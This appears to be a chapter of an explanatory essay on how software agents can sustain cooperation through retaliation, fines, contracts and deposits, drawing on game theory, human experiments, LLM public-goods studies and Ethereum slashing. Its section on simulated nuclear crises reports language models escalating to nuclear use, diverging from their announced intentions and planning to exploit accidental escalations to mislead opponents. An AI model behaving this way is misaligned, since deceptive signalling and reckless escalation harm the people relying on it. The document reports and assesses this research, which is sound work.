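*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studies this problem in learning agents. Most research on teaching agents to cooperate uses games with one obvious cooperative outcome, but bargaining problems have several, and the agents prefer different ones. The researchers found that learning methods that usually produce cooperation often failed in such games because agents trained separately could settle on incompatible norms.

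One proposed remedy gave agents more than one acceptable norm, so that an agent could switch to its partner's when the two disagreed. This increased cooperation considerably. An agent that accepts many norms can cooperate with more partners, but a partner can exploit this by insisting on whichever norm favours itself. An agent that accepts only its own norm is harder to exploit but more likely to end up in a permanent conflict. Owners can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance on what counts as a defection, which is easier to do in a contract than through punishments.

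### When each reply is harsher than the last

So far, a relay could drop at most one packet per round. Now suppose 1,000 packets travel in each direction every round, so a retaliation can vary in size. For each dropped packet, the relay that drops it saves 2 points and the other relay loses 3.

A fault makes A drop ten of B's packets. B intends to retaliate equally, but overestimates its loss by 20 per cent and drops 12. A makes the same mistake and drops 14.4 on average. After n replies, the number dropped is 10 × 1.2ⁿ, which is about 21 after four replies and 62 after ten. By the 26th reply, which takes less than half a minute at one reply per second, a relay would be dropping everything.

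People escalate even faster when they try to match a physical force. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill and colleagues (2003) had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers and told them to use the same force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38 per cent per turn, so it doubled in just over two turns. When people matched a machine's force instead, they pressed too hard when using a finger directly but were accurate when they controlled the force with a joystick. The researchers concluded that the brain reduces the sensation of forces a person's own movement produces, so people underestimate how hard they are pressing.

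A relay's accounting can have the same effect, even though a relay reads numbers from a log and has no such sensations. If B includes resending lost packets when it calculates the harm A does to it, but not when it calculates the harm it does to A, it will consistently return more harm than it received.

The simplest remedy is to retaliate for less than the measured harm. If each relay measures 20 per cent too much and returns 75 per cent of what it measures, each reply is 0.9 times the size of the one before, so the retaliation dies out. At δ = 0.8 this still deters a deliberate offence. If A drops ten packets, it gains 20 points, but B drops nine in reply and A loses 27 points one round later, equivalent to losing 21.6 now. The share returned has to stay between about 69 per cent, below which A would gain by dropping packets, and 83 per cent, above which the replies would grow. This range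 is wider for more patient relays, because a smaller reply is enough to deter them.

### What each safeguard costs

A designer may not know how large the measurement error is, so it is sensible to limit retaliation in other ways too, though each limit also reduces the punishment for some deliberate offences.

If B caps its punishment at 15 dropped packets per round, a feud cannot grow beyond that level. But A then loses at most 45 points from a single reply, discounted to 36 at δ = 0.8, so it can profit by dropping more than 18 packets at once. B could compensate by punishing for longer. At δ = 0.99, A would lose 4,455 points if B dropped 15 packets in every future round, more than the 2,000 A could gain by dropping all 1,000 packets once. Even this would not stop a relay that dropped everything in every round. The cap therefore needs an exception for repeated offences, but a feud would also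 trigger that exception, because each side will have a record of repeated offences by the other.

**Cooling-off periods.** If B waits before it retaliates, A has time to find the fault and resend the packets, but a deliberate offender also has time to profit. With a delay of ten rounds, the lowest δ at which grim trigger works rises from 0.5 to 0.93. B can recover some of the lost deterrence by adding up every offence during the wait and punishing the total. A delay doesn't make each retaliation smaller, so the feud continues at a slower pace unless someone uses the time to investigate.

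**Verification.** Before punishing A, B could ask for a receipt from the packet's destination. This deals with the cause of a mistaken punishment, but some offenders will pass the check with forged or borrowed receipts. If one real drop in five escapes punishment this way, grim trigger's threshold rises to 0.56. Checks also cost money, so B may want to reserve them for punishments above a certain size.

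**Human approval.** A person who must approve a punishment can notice that one missing acknowledgement would explain both sides' records, and so prevent a catastrophic mistake. However, approval may take an hour, while the relays act every second. Requiring approval may also weaken the threat of punishment, because a partner may expect people to refuse a punishment that hurts their own firm. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

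One compromise is to let the relays impose small, reversible punishments themselves and require approval for anything larger. An offender can respond by keeping each offence too small to justify a request for approval. Most firms can accept these losses, because many small thefts are easier to survive than one escalating exchange of automated punishments that shuts down the link.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

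*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having them play national leaders in a crisis wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The models included Meta's Llama-2 Chat and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

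Kenneth Payne, who studies defence at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

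At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. (King's College London's announcement describes the 95 per cent as threats of nuclear strikes.) No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 per cent of moves. After nuclear threats or attacks, opponents became less aggressive only 25 per cent of the time.

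Payne's games also included private evidence. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the result. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. A contrite player would have accepted some retaliation for its own accident, but some models planned to take advantage of theirs. Gemini, for instance, reasoned that its opponent would now think it more reckless than it was, and that it could use this to secure its territorial gains. Announcements did little to clear up such confusion, because the models' actions matched them only about 70 per cent of the time.

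The accidents also complicate the results. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, but in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that they could only make an action more aggressive. It also points out that some of the paper's totals count these accidental escalations as the models' actions.

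The rules also rewarded escalation because, in each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory from the other. The relays both do better if they end a feud, but these players had no comparable reward for mutual restraint. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, which removes the threat of later punishment as the last turn approaches. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation on Payne's 1,000-point scale was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario's story.

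Escalation also depended on the opponent. In a scenario about defending an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a game that lasted 16 turns.

Researchers disagree about what causes the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that it comes from the models' training texts. Books and articles on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve far more than ending a war or accepting a loss. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

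League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, think the escalation may come from the goals that a game sets. They put models in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The models avoided war, even in a version that gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models describe their moves freely instead of picking from a list, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's study mattered.

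These simulations are weak evidence of how a deployed agent will behave. Twenty-one games are too few for precise estimates, and newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. The models were playing characters in a fictional crisis, and the instructions described one of them as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. A deployed agent has a different task, different permissions and usually an owner who can switch it off. The studies do show that the same model can be restrained in one setting and aggressive in another, so good behaviour in a single test is little reassurance.

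League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, changing only whether the game assigns goals and whether the model picks its moves from a list. If escalation depended mainly on those two features of the game, the earlier studies would have measured the game's design more than the models' character.

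## Sharing the work of punishment in a group

Between two relays, the one that suffers from a drop also decides how to respond. In a network of twenty, the victim, the witnesses and the punishers may all be different relays. An agent that withdraws its cooperation from the whole group hurts members who did nothing wrong. A sanction that hits only the offender avoids this, but each agent would rather leave the work of imposing it to others.

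### Paying to fine an offender

Suppose firms A, B, C and D share a radio mast. In each round, every firm has 20 points and decides how many to spend on the mast. Each point spent improves the service enough to earn every firm 0.4 points, including any that spent nothing. Economists call this a public-goods game. The four firms together get back 1.6 points for each point spent, but the firm that spends it gets back only 0.4, so in a single round each firm does best by spending nothing.

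| | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| A, B and C contribute 20, D nothing | 24 | 44 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

Under grim trigger, all four firms stop contributing once any one of them has held back. With T = 44, R = 32 and P = 20, the grim-trigger condition gives a threshold of 12/24 = 0.5, the same as for the two relays. But if D holds back, punishing it also reduces the payoffs of A, B and C by 12 points each per round. They would each earn 24 per round if they kept contributing without D, but only 20 if they carried out the threat, so their owners have a good reason to agree to ignore the offence.

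Suppose any firm can now pay 1 point to take 3 points from another after seeing what everyone contributed. D gains 12 by contributing nothing, because it keeps 20 points and loses 8 in service. A fine of 12 cancels this gain and costs the punisher 4. The mast keeps running, and the fine works even on a firm that cares nothing about the future, because it arrives in the same round as the offence.

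Whether B gains by imposing the fine depends on what D does next. If D contributes 20 in the following round, B earns 8 more. If D does so for only that round, B recovers the cost of the fine when 8δ ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 0.5. If D contributes from then on, the condition is 8δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.8, D's lasting reform is worth 32 points to B, so the fine is worth imposing if it has at least a one-in-eight chance of bringing that about. If B expects D to retaliate once with an equal fine in the next round, punishing costs B 13.6 points, and the chance must be at least 43 per cent. In a known last round, or against a firm B will never meet again, the fine only loses B money.

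A and C would also gain 32 points each from D's reform, so B would prefer one of them to punish D. This is second-order free-riding, in which a firm contributes to the mast but leaves others to punish those who don't. Suppose A, B and C must decide at the same time, without consulting each other, and an offence that goes unpunished now will never be punished. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each imposes the fine with probability 0.65. The offence goes unpunished about 4 per cent of the time, and at least two firms impose the fine 71 per cent of the time, although one would be enough. With nineteen possible punishers who each stand to gain as much, each acts with probability 0.11, and the offence goes unpunished 11 per cent of the time.

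A rota avoids both the gaps and the duplication. One firm is on duty in each round, with a deputy in case the duty firm is the offender. If a firm skips its duty, the next one on the rota fines it one and a half times what it saved, so skipping doesn't pay if δ is at least 2/3. The same rule covers a firm that fails to punish a skipper, and each fine in the chain costs less to impose than the last. All the firms must be able to see who was on duty and whether it paid.

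Punishers can also choose where to spend their money. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, simulated agents on a grid that tend to copy more successful neighbours. One kind of punisher doubled its fine, and the cost to itself, only in groups where at least half the members cooperated. It saved its resources where defectors dominated and spent them at the edges of cooperative areas. These punishers eliminated defectors with a basic fine about 15 per cent lower than punishers that doubled it where cooperators were in the minority. (The abstract presents this as a saving over uniform fines, but the results compare the two doubling rules.)

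### When partners keep changing

The firms at the mast know one another. Suppose instead that four relays meet in new random pairs every round and cannot identify their partners. A relay then cannot single out for punishment the one that defected against it.

Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that a contagious form of grim trigger can still sustain cooperation. A relay that drops a packet, or meets one that does, drops packets in every later round, whoever its partner is. If A drops B's packet, both drop packets in the next round. They have a 2/3 chance of meeting the other two relays in that round, and if they do, all four drop packets from then on. On average, the whole group stops cooperating 1.5 rounds after A's first drop.

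This punishment reaches A more slowly than a direct response from B, because A may exploit another innocent relay first. With the usual payoffs, the threshold is about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair. The threat is credible in a group this small because a relay that has seen a drop gains more by dropping than by trying to slow the contagion.

In a large group, a patient relay may prefer to keep forwarding so that cooperation lasts longer elsewhere. According to *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019), Kandori's construction therefore works only if a relay loses a lot by forwarding to a dropper. Ellison removed this restriction. One method he used was to divide the rounds into separate games. With ten games, rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on form one game, and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on form another. Each game's next round is then ten rounds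 away, so a relay has less reason to protect future cooperation in that game. A drop also affects only one of the ten games.

Without such a device, one error is enough to end all cooperation, as it was under grim trigger with a shared log. In a group of twenty, the number of relays dropping roughly doubles each round at first. Almost all are dropping within six or seven rounds of the first accident, though most never dealt with the relay that had it.

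### Records that tolerate some defections

Contagion punishes everyone because the relays can't identify the offender. A record attached to each relay solves that problem and can also allow for errors. Clark and colleagues studied a large population in which each player carries a count of its past defections, including a few recorded by mistake. When two players meet, each sees only the other's count. Under their tolerant grim trigger, a player stays in good standing until its count reaches a limit, K. Two players cooperate if both are in good standing and defect otherwise.

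A simple count does not show why a relay dropped a packet, so dropping to punish an offender damages a relay's record as much as dropping out of greed. A relay will therefore punish offenders and cooperate with others only if it gains more by dropping against a dropper than against a forwarder, or P − S > T − R. For our relays, P − S is 1 and T − R is 2, so the condition fails. Clark and colleagues proved that in such cases constant defection is the only strict equilibrium (one in which any player who deviates does worse), however the system keeps its count.

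Even when the condition holds, punishments can multiply. A relay must lose some future cooperation for each drop on its record, but every round of mutual dropping also adds a drop to its partner's record, so the partner then loses cooperation too. The outcome depends on g = (T − R) / (R − P), the gain from defecting as a share of what cooperation is worth. The added punishments die out if g is below 1, but if g is 1 or more, they build up and cooperation collapses.

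Clark and colleagues prevented this snowballing by adding a middle group of players, whose counts have reached K but not a second, higher limit. These players cooperate with everyone, even with players who will certainly defect on them. Being exploited is their punishment for past defections, and their records get no worse while they undergo it. The next table shows what the results imply for relays with R = 3 and P = 1, assuming that the relays last a long time and errors are rare.

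| Payoffs | Tolerant grim trigger | With the middle group |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, S = 0 (our relays) | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| T = 5, S = −5 | No cooperation | Nearly full cooperation |
| T = 4, S = −2 | Some cooperation | Nearly full cooperation |

The record counts only defections because, if it also counted cooperation, players could improve their records by inventing cooperative encounters. If players can keep defections off the record, cooperation fails whatever the payoffs, so the registry must also stop a relay from starting again under a new name.

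Software can store more than a count, so the registry could mark a drop as justified when the partner was already in bad standing, as in contrite tit-for-tat. Punishers would then keep their good standing. Kandori showed that patient players can always sustain cooperation with this richer information. The relays could then cooperate at their original payoffs, but they would have to trust the registry to identify correctly who was in bad standing first.

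### Strangers in the laboratory

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, tested contagious punishment with 160 people at Purdue University. Participants played in groups of four, and a computer re-paired them at random every round. The payoffs were T = 30, R = 25, P = 10 and S = 5, and each round had a 0.95 chance of being followed by another. In theory, contagious grim trigger can sustain full cooperation at these payoffs when that chance is only 0.443.

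The researchers compared four versions of the game, with 50 groups in each. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the players earned.

| What players could see or do | Average cooperation | Rounds in which all four cooperated | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only their own partner's move | 59.5% | 28% | 59.5% |
| See all moves, without names | 58.6% | 32% | 58.6% |
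| See only their partner's move, and pay 5 to take 10 from that partner | 74.2% | 50% | 65.2% |
| See all moves, with names | 81.5% | 41% | 81.5% |

Seeing that somebody had defected did not help sustain cooperation when players could not tell who it was. When they could, they mostly defected only on the people who had cheated them, and paid little attention to how those people had treated others. Agents modelled on human behaviour may therefore ignore much of a public record of past play.

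In theory, nobody should have paid for the fine, because players could not recognise the offender later and gained nothing from the offender's loss. Yet players who had cooperated with a defector paid to punish in 58 per cent of cases. In the following round, 76 per cent of these punishers cooperated, compared with 47 per cent of the victims who had not paid. The difference was smaller among defectors. Of those punished by a cooperator, 34 per cent cooperated in the next round, compared with 24 per cent of those who escaped punishment. The fine seems to have helped mainly by giving victims an alternative to defecting on the next stranger, although more cooperative people may simply have been more willing to pay. The cost of the fine also used up much of the benefit, so efficiency rose by less than 6 percentage points while cooperation rose by almost 15.

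Groups of four may be unusually favourable to cooperation. When Camera and Casari ran the basic version with groups of 14, cooperation averaged only 23.6 per cent. In the groups of four, it rose from 55 per cent in the first two games to 67 per cent in the last two. A later study, *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2012), found that players did not get better at coordinating on cooperative strategies with experience, that their individual strategies varied widely, and that grim trigger described them poorly.

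### People who punish, and whom they punish

In public-goods experiments, people who cannot punish typically start by contributing about half their money and give less as the game goes on. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that fines can reverse this decline. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives figures for a ten-round game with the same payoffs and fines as the mast example. In the last round, people contributed an average of 3.0 of their 20 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

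People also punish when they have nothing to gain. Camera and Casari point out that in Fehr and Gächter's experiments with changing partners, people did not punish less as the end approached, and they seemed to be driven by strong negative emotions. Such anger partly solves the second-order problem, because people pay for fines that a calculating player would leave to others. A program has no such motive unless its designer supplies one or it learns something similar in training.

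The same willingness to punish can damage cooperation. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) compared societies and found that in some, people often fined those who had contributed most. One explanation is that free-riders take revenge on the cooperators they suspect of fining them. This antisocial punishment makes contributing more expensive and fines less effective. At the mast, a fine of 12 on each firm that contributed 20 would raise its cost of contributing from 12 to 24. Software agents can avoid the problem if the rules allow fines only for contributions below an agreed amount.

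### Language models in public-goods games

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, agents could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member or give that member 1. The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

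| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.6 | 70% | 88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 22 |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 48% | 8 |
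| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 |

*One run each; the other figures average five runs.

The four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. People in a similar experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues contributed 18.3 on average, close to Llama's figure. They used 166 punishments for every 100 rewards, whereas all the language models used more rewards than punishments.

The researchers conclude that better reasoning may make models less cooperative. Their evidence is limited because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the others in more than their reasoning. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort agents swung between cooperating and free-riding in their single run. The choice of group doesn't fully explain contributions either, since o3-mini at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions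 and still contributed only about half its tokens.

The threat of punishment may have had little to do with Llama's cooperation. Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens on average when the researchers reduced the effect of a punishment token from 3 to 1, and 18.5 when they instead tripled the cost of punishing. Each variation had only one run.

Teo tested this more directly by running the same models with and without punishment. The models were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four copies of a model played together for ten rounds. For every size, the final contribution was lower with punishment, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In people, it was about 12 tokens higher with punishment.

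Agents at three of the six sizes tended to punish higher contributors more, while those at the largest size tended to punish lower contributors more. These patterns changed with the wording of the instructions, so Teo treats them as provisional. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it imposed in the next. The program that processed the agents' replies counted any it could not parse as zero punishment, so the agents may have tried to punish more often than it recorded.

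The design may explain the low rate of retaliation. When agents chose whom to punish, their prompt listed only the current round's contributions. It left out how much punishment an agent had received and stated that targets would not know who had punished them. None of the contribution prompts printed in the paper mentions the punishment stage. If Teo used those prompts unchanged, agents could have inferred only from their earnings that low contributions might cost them, so the fines had little chance to deter anyone.

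The two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Teo |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether sanctions exist | Each agent, every round | The researcher |
| Available sanctions | Punishments and rewards | Punishments only |
| Record of past sanctions | Shown to agents | Absent from the printed prompts |
| Comparison without sanctions | None with assigned groups | Same models, same game |

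Their results are therefore compatible. Agents already inclined to contribute may also prefer a group with sanctions. If so, the high contributions that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observed in that group are weak evidence of the sanctions' effect. Teo's comparison avoids this problem, but the agents may not have known enough to respond to the threat. It remains unclear whether knowing that others can fine it makes a language model contribute more. Both studies also used groups of identical models, and newer models have since surpassed the ones tested. To answer the question, researchers would need to randomly assign current models to games with and without fines, and explain the fines before asking for contributions.

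They would also need to measure what agents earn after paying for punishments. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a ten-round public-goods game with fines. When the agents could send one another a one-word message, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent of the maximum, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the loss to agents exploiting and punishing those that signalled they would cooperate. When they raised the return on contributions from 1.6 to 4 times the amount paid in, messages brought contributions to 100 per cent and increased average earnings from 458 to 480 tokens.

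## Handing punishment to a contract, deposit or third party

When firms punish one another directly, each hopes that another will bear the burden of punishing, and a victim that retaliates can start a feud. Firms can avoid both problems by agreeing on a penalty in advance and letting a third party collect it. Each firm leaves a deposit with a custodian, which deducts a set fine whenever the log records a drop by that firm's relay.

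A fixed penalty is most useful where retaliation fails. If A's δ is 0.4, the contract ends this round or the two will never meet again, B cannot keep A forwarding by threatening to drop packets later. A prompt fine still works, because it doesn't depend on future dealings. It also prevents feuds, since neither relay has to respond to the other's drops. However, the owners need evidence that the custodian can check, and both must trust the custodian with the money.

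### How large the fine must be

Suppose the custodian fines a relay with probability d if it dropped a packet and with probability f if it forwarded. If the fine is D, A expects to lose dD by dropping and fD by forwarding. Dropping gains T − R, so it does not pay if

(d − f) × D ≥ T − R.

With a detection rate of 0.9, a false-positive rate of 0.01 and a gain of 2, the fine must be at least 2 / 0.89, or about 2.25. An honest relay then loses about 0.02 points per round to false entries.

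| Detection rate (d) | False-positive rate (f) | Smallest fine that deters | Honest relay's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 8.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 13.33 | 1.33 |

The firms can make up for poor detection with a larger fine, and honest relays lose little as long as false entries are rare. If false entries are also common, honest relays lose much of what they gain by cooperating.

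The fine also works without A having to believe that B will cooperate, which grim trigger requires. If B drops, A gains only 1 by dropping too, so a fine of 2.25 makes forwarding the better choice whatever B does.

The deposit usually has to be much larger than one fine. If the log arrives once an hour, A could drop 3,600 packets before the custodian reacts. The log would show about 3,240 of these, so the deposit must cover about 7,300 points in fines. A must top up the deposit after paying a fine, and the custodian must hold it until the last log arrives, or A could withdraw the money and then start dropping packets. The owners should base the fine on the largest gain they expect, because a fine of 2.25 would not deter a relay that gained 3.

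### Who should receive the money

A fine paid to B, like the earlier transfer between relays, only moves points from one relay to the other, so honest relays still average 3. They would average 2.98 if the custodian destroyed the money. If the relays instead punished by mutual dropping, using the same log, the mildest punishment that deters would leave them averaging 2.95.

However, B now gains 2.25 from every false accusation that the custodian accepts. If the custodian accepts one false claim in ten, charging B 0.25 for each rejected claim removes the profit from lying. Honest victims who cannot prove their case also pay this charge, so it should be no higher than necessary.

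The fine can also overcompensate the victim. B loses 3 points from a real drop. If it received more than about 3.37 in compensation, it would be better off when A dropped a packet, and might try to cause drops by sending traffic when A's radio was overloaded. If deterrence requires a larger fine, the custodian can destroy the excess. It should not keep the excess, because it would then profit from finding relays guilty.

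### How Ethereum punishes contradictions

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of payments that many independent computers keep in agreement. An operator who wants to help maintain it locks up at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and runs a program called a validator. Validators propose blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks belong in the record. They earn ether for this work, but a validator that breaks certain rules is slashed, which means it loses some or all of its deposit and its place in the network.

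Validators sign all their proposals and votes. Each vote includes a link from an earlier checkpoint in the record to a later one. As eth2book.info's *Slashing* explains, all the slashable offences are contradictions:

- proposing two different blocks for the same position in the record
- casting two different votes for the same later checkpoint
- casting a vote that surrounds another, such as one from checkpoint 1 to 4 and another from 2 to 3.

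The validator's two conflicting signed messages are enough to prove the violation. Any computer can check the signatures, and an accuser cannot forge them without the validator's secret key. The false-positive rate is therefore close to zero for a validator that keeps its key safe and never signs conflicting messages.

A validator's absence leaves no such proof, because a missing vote may mean that the operator switched off the validator or that the network lost the message. Ethereum's public guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, describes a much lighter penalty for absence. A validator that misses a checkpoint vote loses as much as it would have earned by voting, and one that fails to propose a block only misses the reward. Finalising the record requires two-thirds of the total stake. If too many validators are absent to reach that threshold, the penalty becomes heavy, and the absent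 validators' deposits shrink until the active ones hold two-thirds.

Slashing has several parts, starting with an initial penalty. Ethereum's *Electra*, the protocol specification that introduced the present rules, sets this penalty at 1/4,096 of the validator's stake, or about 0.008 ETH out of 32, and later versions have kept that figure. In late November 2026, The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that the main network was still running Fusaka, the December 2025 upgrade, and that its successor had no launch date.

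A slashed validator cannot withdraw the rest of its deposit for about 36 days. During that time it also pays penalties for missed votes, which Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts at about 0.05 ETH. An isolated offence therefore costs less than 0.2 per cent of a 32 ETH deposit, plus the income lost through expulsion.

Halfway through the wait comes a further penalty that depends on how many others were at fault:

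penalty = the smaller of B and 3SB / T.

Here B is the validator's stake, S is the total stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T is the total stake in the network.

| Share of total stake slashed (S / T) | Further penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001 ETH |
| 1 per cent | 0.96 ETH |
| 10 per cent | 9.6 ETH |
| One-third or more | 32 ETH |

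One validator that contradicts itself does little harm. Attackers need at least a third of the stake to make the network finalise two conflicting records, and at that share the penalty reaches the whole deposit. The formula penalises a software fault that affects many honest validators at once in the same way as an attack. Operators can limit that risk by avoiding the most widely used software, and according to the public guide, the penalties strongly encourage this.

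### Accidents with backups

Most known slashings seem to have been accidental, although the guide describes slashable offences as very difficult to commit by accident and a sign of malicious intent. According to eth2book.info, every known slashing except one happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to avoid the small penalty for being offline if one failed. The two copies signed contradictory messages, which incurred a larger penalty. The exception was a validator that attacked a service for distributing blocks. The signatures proved what each validator had signed, but not why.

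Benjamin Edgington, who wrote the guide at eth2book.info, thought the initial penalty was too harsh when it was 1/32 of the stake, because in practice it had only punished small operators for such mistakes. The case for reducing it grew stronger when Ethereum decided to let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate, the initial penalty for a validator holding that much would have been 64 ETH, compared with 0.5 ETH now. In a note on that change, mikeneuder argued for keeping heavy penalties for critical attacks without putting operators who combined their validators at unnecessary risk.

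Under the current rules, the validator whose block includes the evidence receives 1/4,096 of the offender's stake, equal to the initial penalty. An operator that reports its own offence could therefore recover that penalty, so deterrence has to come from expulsion and the later penalties.

The Lightning Network, a system for fast Bitcoin payments, punishes a similar mistake far more severely. Two parties lock bitcoin in a channel and pay each other by signing new divisions of the balance. Either can close the channel by publishing the latest division on the Bitcoin blockchain. Whenever they sign a new division, each gives the other a secret that cancels the old one. If A publishes an outdated division, B can use the secret to take the entire balance, if it acts within a time limit set when the channel opened.

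Suppose a channel holds 100 units, and A's share is now 40 but was 90 under an older division. If A publishes the older division, it gains 50 if B fails to notice and loses 40 if B responds in time. Cheating doesn't pay if B responds with a probability of at least 50/90, or about 0.56. If A has only 1 unit left and once had 99, that probability must be at least 98/99, or about 0.99. The protocol therefore makes each side keep a small reserve in the channel, and a party that expects to be offline can have a "watchtower" service monitor the blockchain.

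A party that restores its software from an old backup may publish an outdated division of the funds by mistake. It can then lose everything in the channel, even if the old division gave it less than it was owed. Lightning software reduces this danger by having the two sides compare their records when they reconnect, so that the side with outdated records can ask the other to close the channel instead of publishing anything itself.

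By contradicting itself once, a party to a Lightning channel can steal most of the channel's funds from the other party, whereas a single Ethereum validator gains little from doing so, so Lightning needs a heavier penalty. Lightning also cannot use the behaviour of other users to judge whether a mistake was part of an attack. Designers should expect agents that sign binding messages to restart or be duplicated, and should make each agent check a permanent record of what it has already signed before it signs again.

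### Mediators and contracts between language models

Engineers write slashing rules, but language models can also negotiate their own. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of sustaining cooperation among their six models in the same four dilemmas. The models repeated the game with one partner, changed partners and saw each new partner's history, appointed a mediator, or signed a contract. For the mediator and the contract, each model proposed a design and voted for every proposal it approved of. The winning proposal applied to a single game.

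For the relays, a mediator could be a program with a published rule. If both relays let it choose for them, it forwards for both. If only one does, it drops for that relay. A relay never loses by handing over its choice, because both earn 3 if the partner does the same, and otherwise the mediator drops, which is what the relay would have chosen anyway. A contract could instead require any relay that drops a packet to transfer more than 2 points to the other, which makes forwarding the better choice whatever the partner does.

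The next table shows average scores before and after simulated selection for higher-scoring models, on the same scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, including past partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | – |
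| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did poorly, although in theory it can sustain full cooperation. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, so a good record earned no reward. Giving models more information about past partners seems to have made the results worse. The method of simulating selection did not work for reputation because partners changed every round.

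Contracts worked better than mediation mainly because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to use the mediator they had helped to choose. Once selection had reduced the numbers of these two models, contracts and mediation worked equally well. One good proposal was often enough, since every model could vote for it.

Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 3 Flash, running without reasoning, scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, less than its 0.62 under repetition, though its results varied widely. Contract payments only move points between players, so a score above 1 came at others' expense. Tewolde and colleagues observed that Claude could be too generous under contracts.

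These games recorded every action correctly, made payments automatically and charged nothing for mediators or contracts. The scores therefore measure how well models can design and accept a binding rule, without accounting for false positives, disputes or the cost of enforcement.

### Contracts, complaints and sanctions in a marketplace

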